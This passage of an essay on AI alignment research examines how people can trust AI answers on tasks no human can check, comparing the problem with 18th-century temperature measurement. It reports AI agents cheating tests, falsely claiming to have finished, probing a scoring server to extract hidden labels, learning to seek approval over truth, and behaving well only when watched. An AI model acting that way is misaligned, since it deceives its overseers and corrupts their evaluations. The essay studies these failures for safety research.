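Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a more systematic way to make such predictions in 2025, using *persona vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. They mainly studied three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts. The method works as follows:

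1. Another language model writes instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it, along with questions that could bring it out.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions.
3. The researchers average its internal activity over the answers that show the trait and over those that don't. The difference between the averages is the persona vector.

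Adding the vector to the model's activity made the trait appear in its answers. This is better evidence that the vector has a causal role than a correlation would be, such as the one between attention heads and rule-following described earlier.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on a range of datasets. Some datasets contained answers that openly showed a trait, while others contained only mistakes in a single subject, such as medicine, mathematics or programming. They measured how far each model's activity had moved along a persona vector and how strongly its answers showed the trait. The two measurements had correlations of 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

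They could also make a forecast before training. For each prompt in a dataset, they compared the answer in the data with the model's own answer and measured the difference along the persona vector. The larger the average difference, the more of the trait the model tended to show after training on that dataset. The method also worked on real conversations between people and chatbots. Training on the conversations with the largest differences strengthened the trait more than training on randomly chosen ones, even after another language model had filtered out conversations that openly showed the trait.

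Side effects that don't resemble anything in the training data used to take experts by surprise. Developers can now screen the data for them, which is a real advance. But the forecast is a fitted relationship, like a scaling law, and researchers have established it for short training runs on fairly small models. They also need to name a trait before they can look for it. If someone had made a vector for "evil" in 2024 and applied it to the insecure code, they might well have foreseen the problem, but nobody had a reason to try. A theory of learning would have to derive from the data which traits will change, including those nobody has thought to look for.

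## Where the comparison breaks down for tasks no human can check

Researchers using persona vectors could confirm their forecasts by questioning the trained models, but nobody can confirm an answer that way on a task no human can check. Scientists in the 18th century faced a similar problem when they wanted to measure temperatures beyond the range of any thermometer.

### Wedgwood's pyrometer

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells this story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Most good thermometers of the time contained mercury, which freezes at −39 °C and boils at 356 °C. Outside that range they could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, give the example of Johann Gmelin, who recorded −120 °F (−84 °C) in Siberia because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen.

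The English potter Josiah Wedgwood couldn't use a mercury thermometer in his kilns because they were far hotter than mercury's boiling point. In 1782 he proposed measuring their heat by how much clay shrank. A potter put a small piece of clay in the kiln, let it cool, and slid it into the narrowing gap between two metal bars. The hotter the kiln, the more the clay shrank and the further it slid along the engraved scale.

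To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, Wedgwood used silver, whose expansion he could compare with a mercury thermometer at lower temperatures and with his clay at higher ones. He concluded that his scale started at 1,077.5 °F and that each of his degrees equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. This conversion gave melting points in Fahrenheit.

| Metal | Wedgwood degrees | Converted to °F | Modern value in °F |
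|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,984 |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | about 2,100 |

Wedgwood had assumed that silver expands and clay shrinks at constant rates as the temperature rises, even in ranges nobody had checked. The French chemist Guyton de Morveau later lowered the scale's starting point and roughly halved the size of its degree. That brought copper down to 2,205 °F but left cast iron at about 8,700 °F, about four times the correct figure, so no single size of degree could have made the scale right. The clay also wrongly put silver's melting point above copper's, an error the conversion can't have caused. People soon doubted the whole method, according to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023).

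The scientists who checked Wedgwood's thermometer had no correct one to compare it with, so they used several other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum or air, the amount of ice that a hot object melts, and the time it takes to cool. Each method relied on an untested assumption. The ice method, for example, assumes that an object gives off the same amount of heat for every degree it cools. Chang points out that these methods were no better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their values for the melting point of silver ranged from 1,000 to 2,233 °F. Most were between 1,680 and 1,900 °F, and all were far below Wedgwood's.

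The same approach worked better in the cold. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an electrical thermometer that he had compared with an air thermometer, and got −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. Henri Victor Regnault later tested whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This was a reason to prefer air thermometers, although they could all have been wrong in the same way.

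Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build better ones, and then correct the original. A new standard has to agree with the old one wherever both work and fit what people already know about the new range. This precedent is encouraging for uncheckable tasks because scientists learned to trust readings in a range where they had no correct answers to compare them with. But they had several advantages that people who rely on neural networks often lack.

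### A statement that anyone can examine

Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, so anyone can work out what it implies about a new case, including people who want to refute it. Wedgwood's method was also simple enough for critics to identify its doubtful assumption, that clay shrinks uniformly. But a large network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can list the assumptions behind its answers.

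One reply is that a network's answers can be short and public even if the network isn't. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A physicist can assess a textbook on string theory by following its arguments. Someone who can't follow them can ask who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it. If a network proposed a new law of physics, scientists could test the law without understanding the network.

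People usually need to know something about how an output was produced to judge it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were far more intelligent than any human, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer who finds no mistake in a network's argument likewise has to consider whether the network could produce a flawed argument that looks this good.

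The difference between a short theory and a large network matters most on tasks no human can check, because people can't judge the output by itself and have to judge the process that produced it.

### What is true and what people approve of

Scientists' beliefs don't affect whether their predictions come true. Many astronomers expected to find the planet Vulcan, but it wasn't there. A network trained on human labels, however, gets its feedback from people, so it may learn to give answers they approve of.

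Suppose reviewers label 1,000 arguments as sound or unsound. They label 950 correctly but accept 50 unsound arguments that all contain the same subtle statistical mistake. A network trained on these labels could learn to predict whether an argument is sound, or whether the reviewers would accept it. The two rules differ only on the 50 mislabeled arguments. If the network then judges 1,000 harder arguments, and the reviewers would be wrong about 400 of them, the two rules would differ on those 400.

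| Rule | Training labels it matches | Correct answers on the harder arguments | Harder answers the reviewers would mark as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument sound? | 950 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Would the reviewers accept it? | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

The labels here fit the second rule better, whereas the photos in the cat-and-dog example fitted both rules equally well. Training would therefore tend to favour the second rule, and so would a test that used the same reviewers' labels. Developers could make both rules fit equally well by removing the 50 mislabelled arguments, but they don't know which ones those are.

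If the reviewers' mistakes were random, no simple rule would predict them, and the network might well learn to recognise sound arguments instead. The danger comes from mistakes that follow a pattern. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human approval does not establish correctness on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They also expect training on human feedback to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they are least likely to notice.

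Scientists also want approval from referees, employers and funders, and whole fields have been wrong for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues cite the ether, which 19th-century physicists widely accepted until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. So the contrast with science is one of degree. But the experiment could correct physicists because its result didn't depend on what they thought of the ether, and human labels on a task no human can check don't provide that kind of correction.

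For some tasks, developers can train a model without human labels by rewarding it when its program runs correctly or its answer to a mathematical problem is right. However, the model may still find a way to get the reward without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues report that on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples.

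A model that performs honestly on tasks people can check may still behave differently on tasks they can't. Models already write well even though there is no exact test for good writing, and some people take this as a sign that their abilities will carry over to uncheckable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue in reply that people can easily recognise good writing, so they can train models on it directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how models will do on tasks where human judgment is unreliable.

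### Waiting for the answer

Scientists eventually test most of their extrapolations. Galle looked for Neptune the same month he received Le Verrier's prediction, and instrument readings confirm or refute a weather forecast within days. Wedgwood's conversion was wrong by thousands of degrees, but others could discover the mistake by trying other methods on the same metals.

Researchers can eventually check a forecast of a drug's effects over thirty years, but patients need to know now. Carlsmith uses the term *conceptual research* for work that people have to judge by thinking and arguing, because neither an experiment nor a formal method can settle it in time. His examples include philosophy and long-range forecasting. By this definition, a question can have a definite answer that no one can check by the time it is needed.

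Researchers can partly get around the delay by testing forecasts of past events. Carlsmith suggests training a model only on data from before a certain date and asking it to forecast what happened afterwards. If the data ended in 1990, researchers could immediately score its thirty-year forecasts for the drugs of that time. This would be much better evidence than a score on exam questions, because the task is the same. But training a separate model is expensive, and the result would be about a model trained on much less data than the one people want to use. Researchers would also face the extrapolator's circle again, because they would have to assume that today's drugs resemble those of 1990 in the ways that matter.

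For some tasks, waiting is dangerous as well as slow. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the task of assessing whether a new AI system is safe to use. If reviewers wrongly conclude that it is, they may discover their mistake only after the system has caused serious harm.

### Ten judges that count as three and a half

The temperature measurements that replaced Wedgwood's depended on different physical processes. A flaw in the theory of how platinum expands would not change how much ice a hot object melts, so both methods were unlikely to make the same error. Agreement between several AI models on the same question is weaker evidence, because models often learn from similar data by similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

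*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On another collection of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to agree more, but more accurate models also shared more errors even when they differed in both. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that models' mistakes may become more alike just as they become harder for people to detect.

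Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much such agreement is worth. Their judges were language models that had to decide which of two responses was better. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), they provide about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For a group of ten judges, five small models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21, so the ten counted as only about 3.5. This figure measures the loss of information and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

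Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

An imperfect answer key could explain much of this. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong and that each judge independently makes mistakes 3% of the time. The judges would all seem to fail on the questions with wrong reference answers. Their measured accuracy would be about 92% and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.59, even though they never influenced each other or shared a flaw. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the reference answers hardly changed their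 result for the ten weaker judges, but such errors matter more for judges that are nearly always right. Researchers therefore need a very reliable answer key to measure how much accurate judges share mistakes, and they don't have one for a task no human can check.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge, built for making decisions, tended to be wrong on the same cases. This could be due to shared training or to disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard.

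Developers could choose judges that are less alike. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same examples, the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for three strong models alone. Adding independent judges is less useful if they are wrong about a third of the time. Pouillet could add alcohol thermometers to his comparison because they were accurate as well as different.

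Kim and colleagues also found that when one model grades another, the grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong wherever it is mistaken.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization test whether a model can do better than a flawed teacher. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a training method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It had done more than imitate its teacher, though it still did worse than a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The method closed much less of the gap between the teacher and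 a correctly trained GPT-4 when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

(student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same student would be right 80% of the time if trained on true labels, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that only equals its teacher has a PGR of 0.

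In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave this problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose methods, run experiments and share results. The teacher was a small open model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student had 4 billion. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

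One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, compares the teacher's labels with the student's initial predictions to estimate how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples. It uses these estimates to correct the labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the improved student. This can work only if the student's predictions contain useful information that the teacher lacks.

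The methods carried over to other tasks with mixed success. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in programming. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's own initial answers, which were much weaker for programming. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, though they tested only one simple way of reading the model's initial opinion.

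All of these scores required known answers. The agents couldn't see the true labels, but a separate server used them to calculate the PGR of every attempt, and the agents used those scores to decide what to try next. They could submit as many attempts as they liked, so some of their success may have come from choosing lucky variants. Some agents also cheated. One method was to change a single answer and see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. On programming tasks, agents ignored the teacher and ran the code to find out whether it worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these attempts, but they hadn't predicted the tricks.

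On an uncheckable task, nobody could look up the answers to calculate a PGR, choose the best method or notice the cheating. Researchers would have to trust a method on the new task because it worked on checkable ones. The results in programming and on the larger model show that this can fail.

The student also had little reason to learn to predict its small teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be much easier for future models to imitate, because so much of their training data is human writing. A student that is very good at predicting people could easily learn the approval rule, even if it would not have copied a small network.

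### From checkable research to the rest

Carlsmith thinks people could still use AI's work on tasks they can check to help with tasks they can't. He discusses alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of this research is experimental, and he expects people to be able to evaluate it about as well as experiments in biology or physics. AI systems could therefore do large amounts of experimental work first, and the results could help people evaluate the conceptual work, where humanity's record is weaker.

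Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the model to reach those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Or they could sort problems into three levels of difficulty, where people can check only the first two. If a model trained on level 1 does well on level 2, that is some evidence that it will do well on level 3.

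There is good evidence that AI can do the first, checkable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For all ten, the agents' top method also improved the result on a test they had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. When the agents optimized for just one test, the improvement did not generalize. They needed several different tests of the same behaviour, much as Pouillet needed several kinds of thermometer. However, Chen and colleagues note that they chose failures that an objective test can measure.

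The second part of Carlsmith's plan is less certain. If people can check the answers at both level 1 and level 2, their labels are right at both levels, and a model that gives the true answer behaves exactly like one that gives the answer people would approve of. The two models start to behave differently at level 3, where people start making mistakes. Success at level 2 is therefore evidence that a model can solve harder problems, but not evidence about whether it aims for truth or approval. The string theory experiment is better in this respect because the people using the model can't judge the answer but somebody else can. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, in which non-experts supervise a task and experts know the right answers. These would show whether a method overcomes non-experts' mistakes, but people would still have to assume that it also overcomes experts' mistakes.

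A model that can recognise tests might behave well only when it detects that it is being checked. Most natural phenomena do not pose this difficulty. A piece of clay, for example, shrinks by the same amount whether or not anyone measures it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a programme in which each generation of AI helps establish that the next one is safe could fail even if no model tries to deceive anyone. Some of the research will contain mistakes that neither people nor models notice. Research done by AI may also contain mistakes that people don't usually make and so don't look for. In one of their examples, a model designs a secret test for bad behaviour and gives the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to review.

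Even if each piece of research is sound by its own standards, people can combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that it's false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about 5%. Reviewers may not know that the papers share an assumption, and perhaps nobody has stated it.

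The sequence of models also resembles Wedgwood's conversion, which used silver to connect mercury to clay. If each of ten generations had a 5% chance of passing on a serious, unnoticed flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 40%. Wedgwood's successors found his mistake with methods that didn't depend on his chain. A safety programme would need similarly independent evidence, such as checks by people who use different methods and don't rely on the earlier models.

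Carlsmith acknowledges most of these dangers. He adds that the first aim is only to match the best human researchers, whose work people can already judge to some extent, and that companies have strong reasons to solve the same problem in other fields. Both points seem right, but neither removes the danger of a convincing mistake in a safety assessment. If a drug company's AI makes such a mistake, a clinical trial may still reveal it before most patients take the drug. Carlsmith's comparison with biology is therefore strongest for individual experiments and weaker for judging what all the experiments imply together.

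### Why a checked proof doesn't need a trustworthy author

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2,021 takes some searching. But anyone can check the answer, 43 and 47, by multiplying, and it doesn't matter whether it came from an expert, a neural network or a lucky guess.

Formal proofs make this possible for much harder mathematics. The author writes every step in an exact language, and a program called a *proof checker* tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by a fixed rule. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum, 2m + 2n, equals 2(m + n), so it is even. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules of arithmetic.

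This matters because models have written convincing but false proofs, as Bowkis and colleagues note. A human reader may overlook the faulty step, but the checker will reject it unless the checker has a bug. People still have to trust the checker, but the part that decides whether a step is valid can be a small, fixed program that experts can examine and test on many proofs. Because the program checks the proof, nobody has to predict how the model will behave on an unfamiliar problem. If the model is unreliable, most of its attempts will fail, but the proofs that pass will be as sound as if a mathematician had written them.

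People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone defines a safe drug as one that causes no deaths in the first year, a correct proof that a drug is safe implies nothing about the second year. The proof also depends on premises about the human body, which a proof checker can't confirm. Proofs can handle the mathematical part of such a forecast, but people still need evidence from experiments and patients for the premises.
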